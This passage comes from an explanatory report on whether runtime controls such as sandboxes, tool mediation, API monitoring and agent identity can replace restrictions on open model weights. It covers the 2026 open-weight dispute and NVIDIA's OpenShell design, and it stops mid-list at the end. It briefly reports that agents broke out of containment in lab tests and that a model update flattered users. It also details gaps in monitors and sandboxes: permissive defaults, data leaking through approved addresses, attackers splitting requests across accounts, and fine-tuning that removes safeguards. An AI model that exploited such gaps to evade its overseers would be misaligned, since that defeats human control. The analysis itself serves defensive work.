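# Can Runtime Environment Controls Substitute for Restricting Access to Model Weights?

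## Model weights, runtime controls and the 2026 dispute

People can limit the harm a powerful AI model does in two main ways. Weight restrictions limit who obtains the model, by withholding, delaying or rationing the file that contains it. Runtime controls limit what the model can reach and do once it is running. A company that keeps its model on its own servers does both at once, so the distinction matters mainly for models that anyone can download. In July 2026 a downloadable Chinese model came close to the best American ones, and technology companies, AI laboratories and US officials argued for weeks over whether to restrict such models and how much of AI safety depends on the weights.

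### What publishing the weights gives up

A language model consists of a program and a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the program's output is useful. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes weights as the parameters that determine how a model prioritises different aspects of its input. Training takes enormous resources, but the finished weights are no harder to copy than any other large file.

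An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights of a closed model stay with the developer, and everyone else uses the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to machines run by the developer or its partners. An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source, because many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and code. Outsiders can then run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Hardware also limits who can run these models, since some need specialised machines while others fit on a personal device, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*.

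Every request to a closed model passes through the provider's machines, which gives the provider most of its power over users. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes the controls a developer loses by publishing a model's weights. A provider can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and act against people who break its rules. It can also filter dangerous requests and answers, and repair or withdraw a faulty model. In April 2025, for instance, outside evaluators found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because withdrawing the file would not remove existing copies.

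Developers can release filters with an open-weight model, and Casper and colleagues think this is well worth doing, but a user who has the model can trivially disable them. Refusals trained into the model itself are somewhat harder to remove. The usual method is fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning undoes any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make removing them burdensome. Licence terms add little protection. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

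Publishing model weights is not necessarily a mistake. The lack of central control that makes open weights hard to police also spreads power more widely and lets outsiders do research that a closed provider might not permit. For example, DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model, let independent researchers study safety on a system near the frontier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that some models might enable acute misuse if released openly, even with safeguards, while keeping others closed might hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power.

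### From staged release to a ban

Developers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. In a staged release, the developer first gives access to a small group of testers, watches for unexpected uses, and adjusts its safeguards or plans before releasing the model more widely. Casper and colleagues also describe splitting a model between the user's device and the developer's server, or locking it to certified hardware. Users cannot run the whole model independently under either arrangement, so Casper and colleagues consider these possible steps towards an open-weight release rather than open-weight releases themselves. It is unclear how often developers take such steps. The researchers found no mention of staged deployment in the documentation of ten of the most downloaded open model families of 2025, though they warn that developers may not document everything they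 do.

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which a developer opens a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed. Governments can go further by requiring a review before release, or by banning models that fail it, models from particular countries, or all open weights. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered whether to restrict open weights, monitor their risks, or simply promote openness. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, it advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time" but to watch for specific risks and keep the option of restricting them later.

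### How an agent is put together

A model on its own takes in text or images and returns text or images. An agent is a system that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) lists the parts of an agent as models, the harnesses that let it observe its context and take action, and the guardrails that constrain it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of Claude, a family of models from Anthropic, and Claude Code, a product that adds a harness to those models for writing software.

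The harness sends the model the task and a list of tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. The model replies with text that names a tool and its inputs. The harness runs the tool, returns the result to the model and waits for the next request, repeating this until the task is finished or something stops it. Many tools also need credentials, meaning the passwords, keys or tokens that let software act on someone's behalf. When an agent deletes a file or makes a payment, the model has only produced a request that other software carried out, so somebody can put a check at each handover.

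Four such checks come up again and again in proposals for runtime control:

- A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and processes a program can reach.
- Tool mediation means checking each action an agent requests against a policy before the harness carries it out.
- API monitoring is the screening of requests, responses and account behaviour by the provider that hosts the model.
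- Agent identity is a credential that lets a service verify which agent is acting and, in some designs, for whom.

The operator, the person or organisation that runs the model, decides which of these runtime controls are in place. A company that hosts models for others decides whether to monitor API requests, whatever its customers prefer, and can do so for both open-weight and closed models. But an operator can also download an open-weight model and run a private copy on hardware they control, where no provider sees the requests.

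### The dispute of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that developers in blind tests by the evaluator Arena preferred K3 to every leading US model for front-end coding, which means building what a website's visitors see. The first reactions somewhat overstated the evidence. Once the weights were out, Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reported that K3 ranked fourth on a leading general index, a little behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A joint British and American government evaluation found K3 significantly below other frontier models at hacking, the ability that worried many officials most. Still, the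 British institute involved had estimated that month that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in cyber abilities by only four to seven months.

Washington already had a stock of possible responses. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials had considered several the year before:

- putting Chinese laboratories on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would in effect cut off US access without a licence;
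- issuing a security advisory to discourage American companies from using Chinese models;
- letting US companies host those models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.

Colleagues worried about innovation had blocked all of these, but K3 revived them. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes the more selective public position the administration had settled on by 24 July. The administration supported open weights in general, but accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and kept sanctions as an option.

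The same day, 25 companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the chipmaker NVIDIA, published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They also argue that open weights help security, because defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use, and many outside reviewers find flaws that a closed company might miss. They acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers cannot control a model after releasing it and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, signed over the following weekend, and by 3 August Microsoft's page for the letter listed more than 270 signatories.

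The letter says little about the environments where models run. NVIDIA addressed them on Monday 27 July, when it and its partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group that builds and shares open security tools. In the founding statement, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, NVIDIA maintains that real safety and security depend on the full set of components around an agent (identity, permissions, harnesses, guardrails, logs and evaluation) and "not just on whether model weights are open or closed". The partners' contributions match this list. NVIDIA released a research framework intended to make agents' behaviour easier to test, trace and audit. The computer maker HPE works on SPIFFE/SPIRE, an identity standard and its software, which can cryptographically verify that an agent is authorised before it reaches company resources. NVIDIA also cited a recent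 intrusion at Hugging Face, the main repository for open models, where staff used an open-weight model to analyse the attack after closed models had refused.

With the word "just", NVIDIA stops short of claiming that the weights are irrelevant. It also does not claim that identity checks or logs would restrain a person who downloads a model in order to attack someone. It accepts that people can strip out guardrails and use open models for cyberattacks. But it argues that closed weights do not stop determined attackers either, and it recommends combining openness with strong safeguards, rules against malicious misuse, rigorous evaluation and quick repair. Nearly all the tools it describes are ones that an operator chooses to install.

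Anthropic had not signed the letter, and critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in an Anthropic post on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, a risk that does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. His secondary fear is of cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with flawed aims. He thinks open weights may carry a higher risk of these than closed ones, because it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them after release. He thinks banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not help, since the people he worries about are unlikely to be running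 legitimate American businesses.

He asks instead for tighter controls on advanced chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed alike. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He wants the tests to determine whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger. He disagrees with the letter that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and he doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while building a defence takes years even in the best case. He presents this as a conjecture about future models, and the letter's confident claim that defenders will benefit more is also a conjecture.

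The companies in this dispute have a commercial interest in its outcome. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that NVIDIA profits from every additional model that needs its chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they hold. According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, the New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. This is in tension with Amodei's post but does not contradict it, since restricting Chinese companies is not the same as banning open weights. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argued less charitably that Anthropic merely wanted to ban everything that makes such models good. Curbs on chips and distillation would indeed slow some of the strongest open developers,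 but the testing rule fits his argument less well because it would also bind Anthropic's own models.

The administration shelved the harsher options. Its voluntary review scheme lets companies submit closed models to the government before release but excludes open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) says the industry campaign went too far. He too calls a blanket ban a terrible idea, but he wants open models to face the same review as closed ones, with a ban on those that fail. The dispute was still unresolved on 2 December, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, as Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*.

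### Willing and unwilling operators

NVIDIA and Amodei contradict each other less than the dispute suggests, because they have different operators in mind. NVIDIA's statement is mostly about a bank or a software company that wants its agents to behave and needs good tools to ensure they do. When Amodei writes that open weights are hard to guard and monitor, he is thinking of someone who wants the model to do harm.

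Whether runtime controls make an agent safer for a willing operator, such as a bank, depends on how well the controls work. Researchers can test this by running the same agent with and without a sandbox and counting how often a malicious web page tricks it into leaking a file. Runtime controls limit an unwilling operator, such as an attacker, only if that operator can't remove them. A sandbox could stop every attack in this test and still do nothing about an operator who deletes it before starting work. Good test results for a bank are therefore no evidence that the controls would limit an attacker. An attacker's ability to delete a sandbox is also no reason for a bank to go without one.

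Both open and closed models can have willing or unwilling operators. A criminal with an account on a closed service is an unwilling operator, but the provider can monitor the account and close it. A hosting company can do the same to a criminal who rents an open-weight model from it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse, but no such firm is involved when an operator runs a private copy. That operator may still need outside services, such as a bank account or a website that admits only agents it can identify, and the owners of those services can set their own conditions. They cannot control what the operator does with the model offline.

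## Design documents: sandboxes and control of tool access

A company that wants to contain its agents can run each one in a sandbox and check the actions it requests. Operating systems and web browsers have used both techniques on untrusted programs for decades. But agents choose each step as they go, so nobody can review in advance exactly what they will do.

NVIDIA has published a detailed design of this kind for OpenShell, an open-source program for running agents under restrictions. OpenShell came out as an early preview in March 2026 and became the core of the larger Open Agent Safety Platform in September. NVIDIA's manuals and announcements describe what OpenShell should do when an operator sets it up correctly, but they are much weaker evidence of how it holds up under attack. NVIDIA also has a financial interest in the full platform because it sells the chips the platform needs.

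### How a sandbox limits a program

A program normally inherits the rights of the person who starts it. If an accountant launches an agent on a work laptop, the agent can read the accountant's files, connect to websites and start other programs. A sandbox takes most of these rights away. On Linux, the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces many of these restrictions. A program cannot open a file or send data without making a request to the kernel, called a system call.

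NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* gives the order in which OpenShell applies its restrictions before an agent starts. OpenShell first gives the agent its own network namespace, a separate view of the network. The only exit leads to a proxy, a program that receives each connection and either forwards or blocks it. Software can often ignore an instruction to use a proxy, but inside the namespace it can reach nothing except the proxy.

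OpenShell then gives up administrator rights and runs the agent as an ordinary user, which limits the damage if the agent escapes. It uses Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, to control which files the agent can use. The agent can read system folders but not change them, and it can write to a working folder and a temporary folder. It cannot open anything the policy leaves out, such as the accountant's saved passwords.

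The last step uses another kernel feature, seccomp, to block system calls that attach new file systems, read another program's memory or create certain new namespaces. An agent rarely needs these calls for office work or coding, and attackers use them to break out of sandboxes. The order of the steps matters because setting up the network requires administrator rights, and dropping those rights requires reading system files that Landlock then restricts. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the controls on files and networks stay in place when the agent runs code it has written or launches other programs.

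OpenShell denies all outgoing connections by default. The operator lists the addresses an agent may contact and, for each address, the programs that may contact it. OpenShell's proxy also takes a digital fingerprint of each program on first use and refuses the connection if the program later changes. An agent therefore cannot swap an approved program for one it has just downloaded. A list of forbidden addresses would be more convenient, but its author would have to anticipate every dangerous address.

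Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires, whether to files, network addresses or credentials. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox enforces least-privilege credential scoping* explains that an OpenShell sandbox receives only the credentials that the operator explicitly attaches to it, and that OpenShell purges them when the operator deletes the sandbox. A coding agent can therefore have the key to a code repository but not the one to the payroll system.

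### One request, from the model to the log

Suppose an agent at a manufacturer has to send a price list to a partner, whose file-sharing service accepts uploads over the web. The model returns text that names an upload tool, the file and the partner's address, and the harness starts a program to make the upload. The request then goes through these steps:

1. The program asks the kernel to open the price list. The kernel agrees only if the file is in a folder that the policy lets the agent read.
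2. The program tries to contact the partner and reaches the proxy. The proxy compares the address, the port and the program with the policy. If the partner is not listed, the proxy blocks the connection and shows the request to the operator, who can approve it.
3. If the operator has switched on inspection for that address, the proxy decrypts the request and reads what it asks the partner's service to do. It can decrypt the traffic because OpenShell has made programs in the sandbox trust a certificate that it generated itself.
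4. The program has sent a placeholder where the partner's service expects a key. Once the checks have passed, OpenShell swaps in the real key, which the agent never sees.
5. The proxy forwards the upload. The partner's reply goes back to the harness, which passes it to the model.
6. OpenShell records the decision. NVIDIA promises an audit trail of every request that the software allows or denies.

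Inspection lets an operator permit some uses of a service and forbid others. In a demonstration from NVIDIA, a program in a sandbox reads a line of text from GitHub, a site where developers store code. The program then tries to post an issue to a project there, and the proxy blocks the request. The error message shows which action was forbidden, so a developer (or the agent) can tell that the policy caused the failure, not a network fault.

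Keeping the key away from the agent prevents theft of the key, but the agent can still use it through the proxy. If a malicious document tricks the agent into uploading the customer database instead of the price list, OpenShell will attach the real key and send the file, because the policy allows that address, program and type of request. At launch, NVIDIA said that even a compromised agent could not leak credentials or private data, though it added that a policy could explicitly allow data out. In the later manual, however, NVIDIA warns that every allowed address is a possible route for leaking data, including the agent's files and conversation history. The manufacturer's best protection is probably to put the price list in the sandbox and leave the database out.

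### Enforcement outside the agent's process

Many agents have safety rules in the instructions that the model reads at the start of a task. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, point out that text arriving later can override these rules because only the model applies them. They compare an agent to a multi-user computer, where the model is like an untrusted user, its tools are like system calls, and the software that runs the agent is like the kernel. An operating system checks each request in code that users cannot alter, rather than relying on users to stay out of each other's files.

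NVIDIA (2026) drew the same lesson from web browsers in its September announcement. It argued that the web was made safe by browsers that stopped trusting the code in web pages and isolated each page in its own tab, rather than by asking web developers to promise good behaviour. The following month, NVIDIA (2026) wrote that "an agent cannot govern itself." In OpenShell, a separate program called the supervisor therefore performs the checks, starts the agent and controls its connections. A central program called the gateway sends policies and credentials to the supervisors, so a company can manage many sandboxes at once.

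NVIDIA's documents differ slightly on how separate the supervisor is from the sandbox. The October article places it completely outside. *How OpenShell Works* describes a supervisor that runs inside every sandbox workload and launches the agent as a restricted child process. This design still keeps the checks out of the agent's process, but the agent and supervisor would run on the same machine and could depend on the same kernel. A serious flaw in that kernel might let an agent get past both the supervisor and the sandbox.

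NVIDIA designed Sentry for cases where the main machine is compromised. NVIDIA (2026) describes a design in which agents run on one set of chips and reach the model through a single path. That path passes through BlueField-4, a data processing unit (a network device with its own processor). Sentry runs on BlueField-4, where it reads the messages between agent and model and enforces access rules. It also examines the memory of the agent's environment for signs of an outside attack or misbehaviour by the agent. Sentry does not depend on software on the main machine, so an agent that took over that machine would not thereby control Sentry.

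Control of the path to the model is useful because an agent needs a reply from the model before each new step. Cutting the path stops the agent from planning anything further, although a program it has already started might keep running. According to NVIDIA, Sentry can isolate an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to leave its software boundary. That would help most with clear violations. An agent that sends the wrong file to an approved partner has not left its boundary, so Sentry would have to recognise the problem from the messages or the agent's behaviour.

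### What was available by late 2026

Mascellino (2026), in *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*, reported on 28 September that NVIDIA had made OpenShell broadly available as open source, with Sentry as an optional hardware layer. On 21 October NVIDIA announced the OpenShell Reference Architecture, a blueprint for combining the software with NVIDIA chips, and said that it was available too. But Pogorelec (2026), in *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries*, reported the same day that hardware manufacturers and cloud providers were still building the infrastructure to run it. NVIDIA had earlier said only that it expected BlueField-4 to reach "early availability" during 2026.

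Mascellino counts more than 100 organisations working with the platform, including Anthropic and Microsoft, but that could cover anything from a trial to a finished product. Pogorelec mentions that the banks BBVA and Santander were "exploring" the architecture. A connection to ServiceNow's software, which companies use to manage their internal work, would let a business revoke an agent's access, and NVIDIA says this would happen within seconds.

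### What cloud providers supply and what they leave to the customer

According to the summary accompanying NVIDIA's announcement, five principles guide the platform, including shared responsibility among AI laboratories, the enterprises that use agents, and hardware providers. OpenShell's technical documents show a similar division of responsibility among the software, the underlying platform, and the customer.

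NVIDIA's OpenShell can run on Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. The cloud platform runs and schedules the containers or virtual machines, stores secrets, confirms users' identities, and provides disks and access to specialised chips. OpenShell adds the file rules, the proxy, the handling of credentials and the security logs. The customer has to connect OpenShell to the platform and decide what each agent may do.

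Some of the security work left to the customer is easy to miss. On a cluster that runs Kubernetes, a common system for managing many containers, OpenShell's certificates protect the connections but do not identify individual users, so NVIDIA tells customers to connect a separate login service. Another safeguard would leave an agent that escaped its container with few powers on the host machine. OpenShell turns this safeguard off by default, it requires a fairly recent version of Kubernetes, and NVIDIA has not verified that it works with the plugin for NVIDIA graphics chips.

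Whatever the customer's policy contains, OpenShell's proxy blocks the internal address that cloud machines can usually query for information about themselves, sometimes including credentials. An agent that reached this address might obtain far more access than the operator intended.

Even a well-isolated machine can host an agent with far too much access. If a customer gives an agent the company's email account and the agent sends confidential files to a stranger, the cloud provider may see only a customer using its own machine. Customers can leave more of the security work to the vendor by buying a managed agent. Pirch and colleagues note that the execution environment, tools and privileges of hosted coding assistants are more tightly controlled than those of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people install and extend themselves. OpenClaw's users have more freedom but must do more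 of the security work themselves.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) covers a wider range of what vendors sell. It rates twenty ways of governing models in use, based on documents from four vendors, and finds that fifteen already had a commercial technical basis in production, meaning that the necessary technology is in use at a major provider. That technology may still fall well short of a complete control that a regulator could rely on.

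### Actions that bypass the mediator

Tool mediation protects only against actions that pass through the mediator. The network namespace forces ordinary connections from inside the sandbox through it, but operators can create exceptions that bypass some checks. For example, NVIDIA warns against listing a model provider's address as an ordinary destination, because an agent with a stolen key could then contact the provider without OpenShell handling the credentials. Operators can also exempt an address from decryption, as some services require, but the proxy then forwards traffic it cannot read.

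The sandbox's checks don't cover tools outside it. If a company isolates its agent but lets it direct an assistant in an employee's browser, where the employee is already logged in, OpenShell can check only the agent's message to the assistant. An agent allowed to post in the company chat could also ask an employee to run a command that the sandbox forbids, and the proxy would process the request as an ordinary chat message.

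The sandbox may also have flaws. NVIDIA launched the platform after several leading AI laboratories reported that, during tests, agents had broken out of the environments meant to contain them. Pirch and colleagues conclude that established operating-system techniques can mitigate many weaknesses in agents, but that some agent behaviors remain insecure by design. An agent that reads strangers' emails and acts on its owner's instructions must take in both as text.

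### Blocked work and loose policies

Strict policies get in the way of legitimate work. A coding agent may need a software library from a site the policy doesn't list, and then have to wait for a person to approve the connection. NVIDIA recommends starting with very few permissions and using the log of refusals to find missing ones. Salesforce has made approval fairly convenient by connecting OpenShell to its Slack messaging service, where users can accept or reject an agent's requests. But each approved address stays open until the operator destroys the sandbox, so a person who approves requests without reading them will steadily undo the policy.

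Several of OpenShell's controls also start in a permissive setting, as its manual acknowledges:

| Control | Default | What the agent can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of requests to an allowed address | Off unless the operator specifies the type of traffic | Send any data through the connection |
| Rules about individual requests | The proxy logs violations but forwards them | Change or delete data despite a rule against it |
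| File rules | The sandbox starts even if the kernel does not support them | Open any file that its user account can open |
| Extra isolation of users on Kubernetes | Off | Keep more power over the host if it escapes |

The manufacturer could therefore write a correct rule against uploads and still have the agent upload files, because OpenShell was only logging violations. This default is sensible because, as NVIDIA warns, enforcing rules before a trial period may break the agent's workflow. Operators should watch the log first and switch to enforcement when the rules look right. If they forget to switch, OpenShell will keep logging violations without blocking them. The missing file rules do trigger a high-severity warning, and operators can tell OpenShell not to start without those rules.

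OpenShell includes a policy prover, which uses formal logic to check whether a policy's permissions exceed a limit set by the operator. According to NVIDIA, it either proves that the permissions stay within the limit or finds a specific action that exceeds it. This is useful when a policy has grown through dozens of small changes, but the operator still has to choose a sensible limit. Several protections failed when Pirch and colleagues tested four agents, including NVIDIA's own NemoClaw. They found that running agents securely takes detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration, which a small firm without security staff may find harder than installing the software.

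### Who installs and configures it

The operator does nearly all of this. OpenShell can run entirely on one person's workstation, where the same person installs it, writes the policy, attaches the credentials and approves the agent's requests. It works with open and closed models, and on machines with no internet connection, which suits a hospital or defence contractor whose data must not leave the building. Running it this way also means nobody outside the organisation needs to know whether the sandbox is in place.

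Some protections cannot be turned off in the settings, such as the ban on running the agent as an administrator and the filter on system calls. These limits help against careless configuration, but OpenShell is open source, so a capable programmer can remove them from the code. Most people who object to the restrictions would not need to change the code, since they could run the model with another harness and no sandbox. Sentry is even easier to decline because it is optional and needs special hardware. To verify that a particular machine was running Sentry, an outsider would need attestation, a cryptographic proof from the hardware about its software.

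Ansari finds that controls kept outside the model can survive fine-tuning even when the model's own safeguards do not, which helps an operator who wants the controls. A bank could adapt an open-weight model, accidentally weaken its trained refusals, and still have a sandbox that blocks unlisted addresses. But the readiness he reports holds only when the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium capability, and he treats open-weight models on people's own hardware as a gap in coverage.

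## Design documents: monitoring at the API and identity for agents

API monitoring and agent identity checks are harder for an operator to refuse than a sandbox, because model providers run the monitoring and websites decide which credentials to require.

### How a provider watches its customers

Monitoring usually begins with classifiers, which are programs (often small models) that score text for signs of forbidden use. A classifier can check a request before the main model answers it, the answer before the user sees it, or both. Checking answers takes extra computing, but it catches dangerous material given in response to an innocent-looking question. When a score passes a threshold, the provider can block the answer, or let it through and record an alert.

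In May 2026, the four vendors whose documents Ansari studied each handled this layer differently. Amazon sells its customers a filter that they configure themselves. OpenAI offers a free moderation service that developers can call before or after their main request. Google lets customers set thresholds for hate speech, harassment, dangerous content and sexual content, but its filter for child abuse material is fixed. Anthropic filters on its own servers, and customers see little more than a notice that the model has refused. A malicious customer would put a configurable filter on its loosest setting.

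A single request rarely shows what someone intends. A question about how malware hides from antivirus software may come from an analyst or a criminal, but an analyst is less likely if the same account also asks for a list of a hospital's IT staff and a draft ransom note. To notice such patterns, a provider has to link requests to accounts and keep them for a while, and all four vendors do so in some form. They also limit how fast each account can send requests. Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 50 requests a minute and its highest standard tier 4,000, so a new customer could not immediately run a large-scale attack.

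Human reviewers can then read the flagged conversations in context and decide what to do. Anthropic's policy allows it to slow, suspend or close an account. A banned user can open another account, go to a different provider or switch to a private copy of a model. Identity checks make a new account harder to get, and Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to collect identity documents and biometric data in certain circumstances. But Ansari points out that checking customers is harder for a provider that answers millions of automated requests than for one that rents out a large cluster for months. A provider that has a customer's name and payment card also still doesn't know much about them, including their nationality.

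Some legitimate work looks like misuse. A security firm testing a client's network needs the same techniques as an intruder, and a vaccine laboratory asks questions that a provider would rather not answer for unverified users. Under vetted access, the provider checks who such customers are and what they are working on, then gives them a more capable model or looser filters. It can attach conditions, such as restricting access to named staff or logging use more closely.

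Most of the tiers Ansari documents are commercial. OpenAI's paid tiers began at $5 of spending and rose to $1,000, which shows little about a customer except that they pay their bills. Google came closer to vetting by requiring an explicit consent step for certain advanced models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A real vetting scheme would have drawbacks. Stolen credentials for a vetted account would be very valuable to an attacker, and a university laboratory would probably pass the checks more easily than an independent researcher.

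### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier detects 95% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. A day's alerts are then:

- true alerts: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- false alerts: 9,999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 50,000
- share of alerts that are true: 95 ÷ 50,095 ≈ 0.19%

Only about one alert in 530 is true, although the classifier is right more than 99% of the time. Malicious conversations are so rare that even a small error rate on harmless ones produces far more false alerts than true ones, which statisticians call the base-rate problem. Better detection would barely help, since catching every malicious conversation would add only five true alerts. For half of the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to roughly one in 100,000.

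The harm from false alerts depends on how the provider responds to them. Blocking only the flagged answer interrupts one harmless conversation in 200, which is annoying but perhaps tolerable. Closing accounts automatically could expel tens of thousands of innocent customers a day. If each alert takes five minutes to review, the provider needs more than 500 reviewers working eight-hour days.

A second classifier can shorten the review queue before anyone reads it. It can be much slower and more expensive than the first because it processes only about 0.5% of the traffic. If it passes on 95% of the malicious conversations it receives and 1% of the harmless ones, reviewers would get about 590 alerts a day, which six people could handle.

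The 1% figure may be optimistic, though. The harmless conversations that the first classifier wrongly flags look suspicious, and a second classifier trained on similar examples may well flag them too. The table shows the results if the second classifier wrongly flags 10% of them instead.

| Stage | Malicious conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
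| First classifier alone | 95 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| With a second classifier, 1% false alarms | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| With a second classifier, 10% false alarms | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |

The second classifier also misses about five of the malicious conversations that the first one caught. Attackers who reword their requests until something gets through would lower detection at both stages.

Evidence from the whole account can help even more. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from a million accounts with ten conversations each, and ten of those accounts produce all 100 malicious conversations. The provider reviews any account with at least three alerts from the first classifier. If false alarms occur at random, only about 15 innocent accounts will have three or more in a day, while practically all ten malicious accounts will reach the threshold. Around 40% of the accounts under review would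 then be malicious. With a threshold of two alerts, about 1,100 innocent accounts would need review.

However, false alarms are concentrated among certain users. A virologist or a computer security teacher may set off the classifier in almost every conversation, and people like them would fill the queue every day. Moving them into a vetted tier would help both them and the reviewers. The malicious users can also adapt by spreading their 100 conversations over 100 accounts. No account then has more than one malicious conversation to flag, so the three-alert rule will probably miss them all. The provider would then have to link the accounts, for example through a shared payment card.

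### What monitoring costs in privacy

Even with the better second classifier, reviewers would read about 500 harmless conversations a day. People ask models about illnesses, divorces and trade secrets, and they might write differently if they expected a stranger to read their messages. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users far more than monitoring training runs, and that the law on query monitoring is less developed than the technology.

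Providers must also store account data to use it as evidence. By default, OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days. Google kept its logs for 90 days, or 60 under a separate arrangement for certain advanced models. Keeping conversations longer helps a provider recognise a slow attack, but it also increases what a thief or an overreaching government can take.

OpenAI lets approved customers exclude their content from these logs or have nothing retained. A hospital may need such an arrangement before it can use the model. The provider can still screen each request as it arrives, but it no longer has the history that would let it connect one suspicious request with another.

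### Workload identity inside an organisation

Providers can see what their models write but often not what happens next. Operators of the databases and websites that receive an agent's requests can see what it does, but they don't know whose agent it is. Credentials for agents are meant to give them this information.

Many people give an agent their own password. *Back to the Future* (2026), a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that nobody can then tell the agent's actions from its owner's. Developers often use an API key instead, a long secret string that gives access to a service. But a key works for anyone who has it, so it does not prove identity, and developers tend to leave keys in configuration files and logs.

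Companies can instead use SPIFFE, an identity standard to which HPE contributes, and its software SPIRE. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes the pair as one way to identify agents among a company's running programs. Suppose an insurer runs an agent that reads claims. When the agent starts, it requests an identity from a SPIRE program on the same machine. SPIRE checks details with the operating system, for example which user account started the agent or which container it runs in, and compares them with entries that the insurer's administrators have registered. If they match, the agent receives a short-lived certificate that carries its name. The agent and the claims database then show each other their certificates.

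The agent needs no permanent password under this arrangement, and a thief who copies its certificate and key has little time to use them. The database can also give the claims agent less access than the payroll agent. SPIRE's developers call the check on the program "workload attestation", but it can rely entirely on software, and someone who controls the machine may be able to fool it.

The certificate proves only that a program matches an entry the insurer wrote, not that the entry was sensible or that the agent is following the right instructions. Several copies of the agent may share one identity, and then the certificate does not show the database which employee asked for the work. SPIRE also helps little when an employee runs an agent on a laptop under their own account because, as NIST warns, the agent can then impersonate the employee.

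NIST's work has so far focused on companies that want to manage their own agents. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of the initial project, though later stages might cover public-facing agents. Galluzzo (2026) reported in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session held on 10 November, that the concept paper had received over 600 formal responses. The demonstration project was still being planned. According to the web page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, will review comments on a rolling basis and has not yet drafted a project description.

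### Signed web requests

A website and a stranger's agent have no shared administrator who could register them both. Sites have mostly recognised automated visitors by their IP addresses and by the User-Agent header, which is text a program sends to identify itself. Anyone can copy that text, and cloud companies rent out their addresses, so it may be hard to tell from an address who is using it.

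Web Bot Auth replaces these clues with a digital signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works:

1. The agent's provider creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address.
2. The agent signs its request with the private key and includes the web address.
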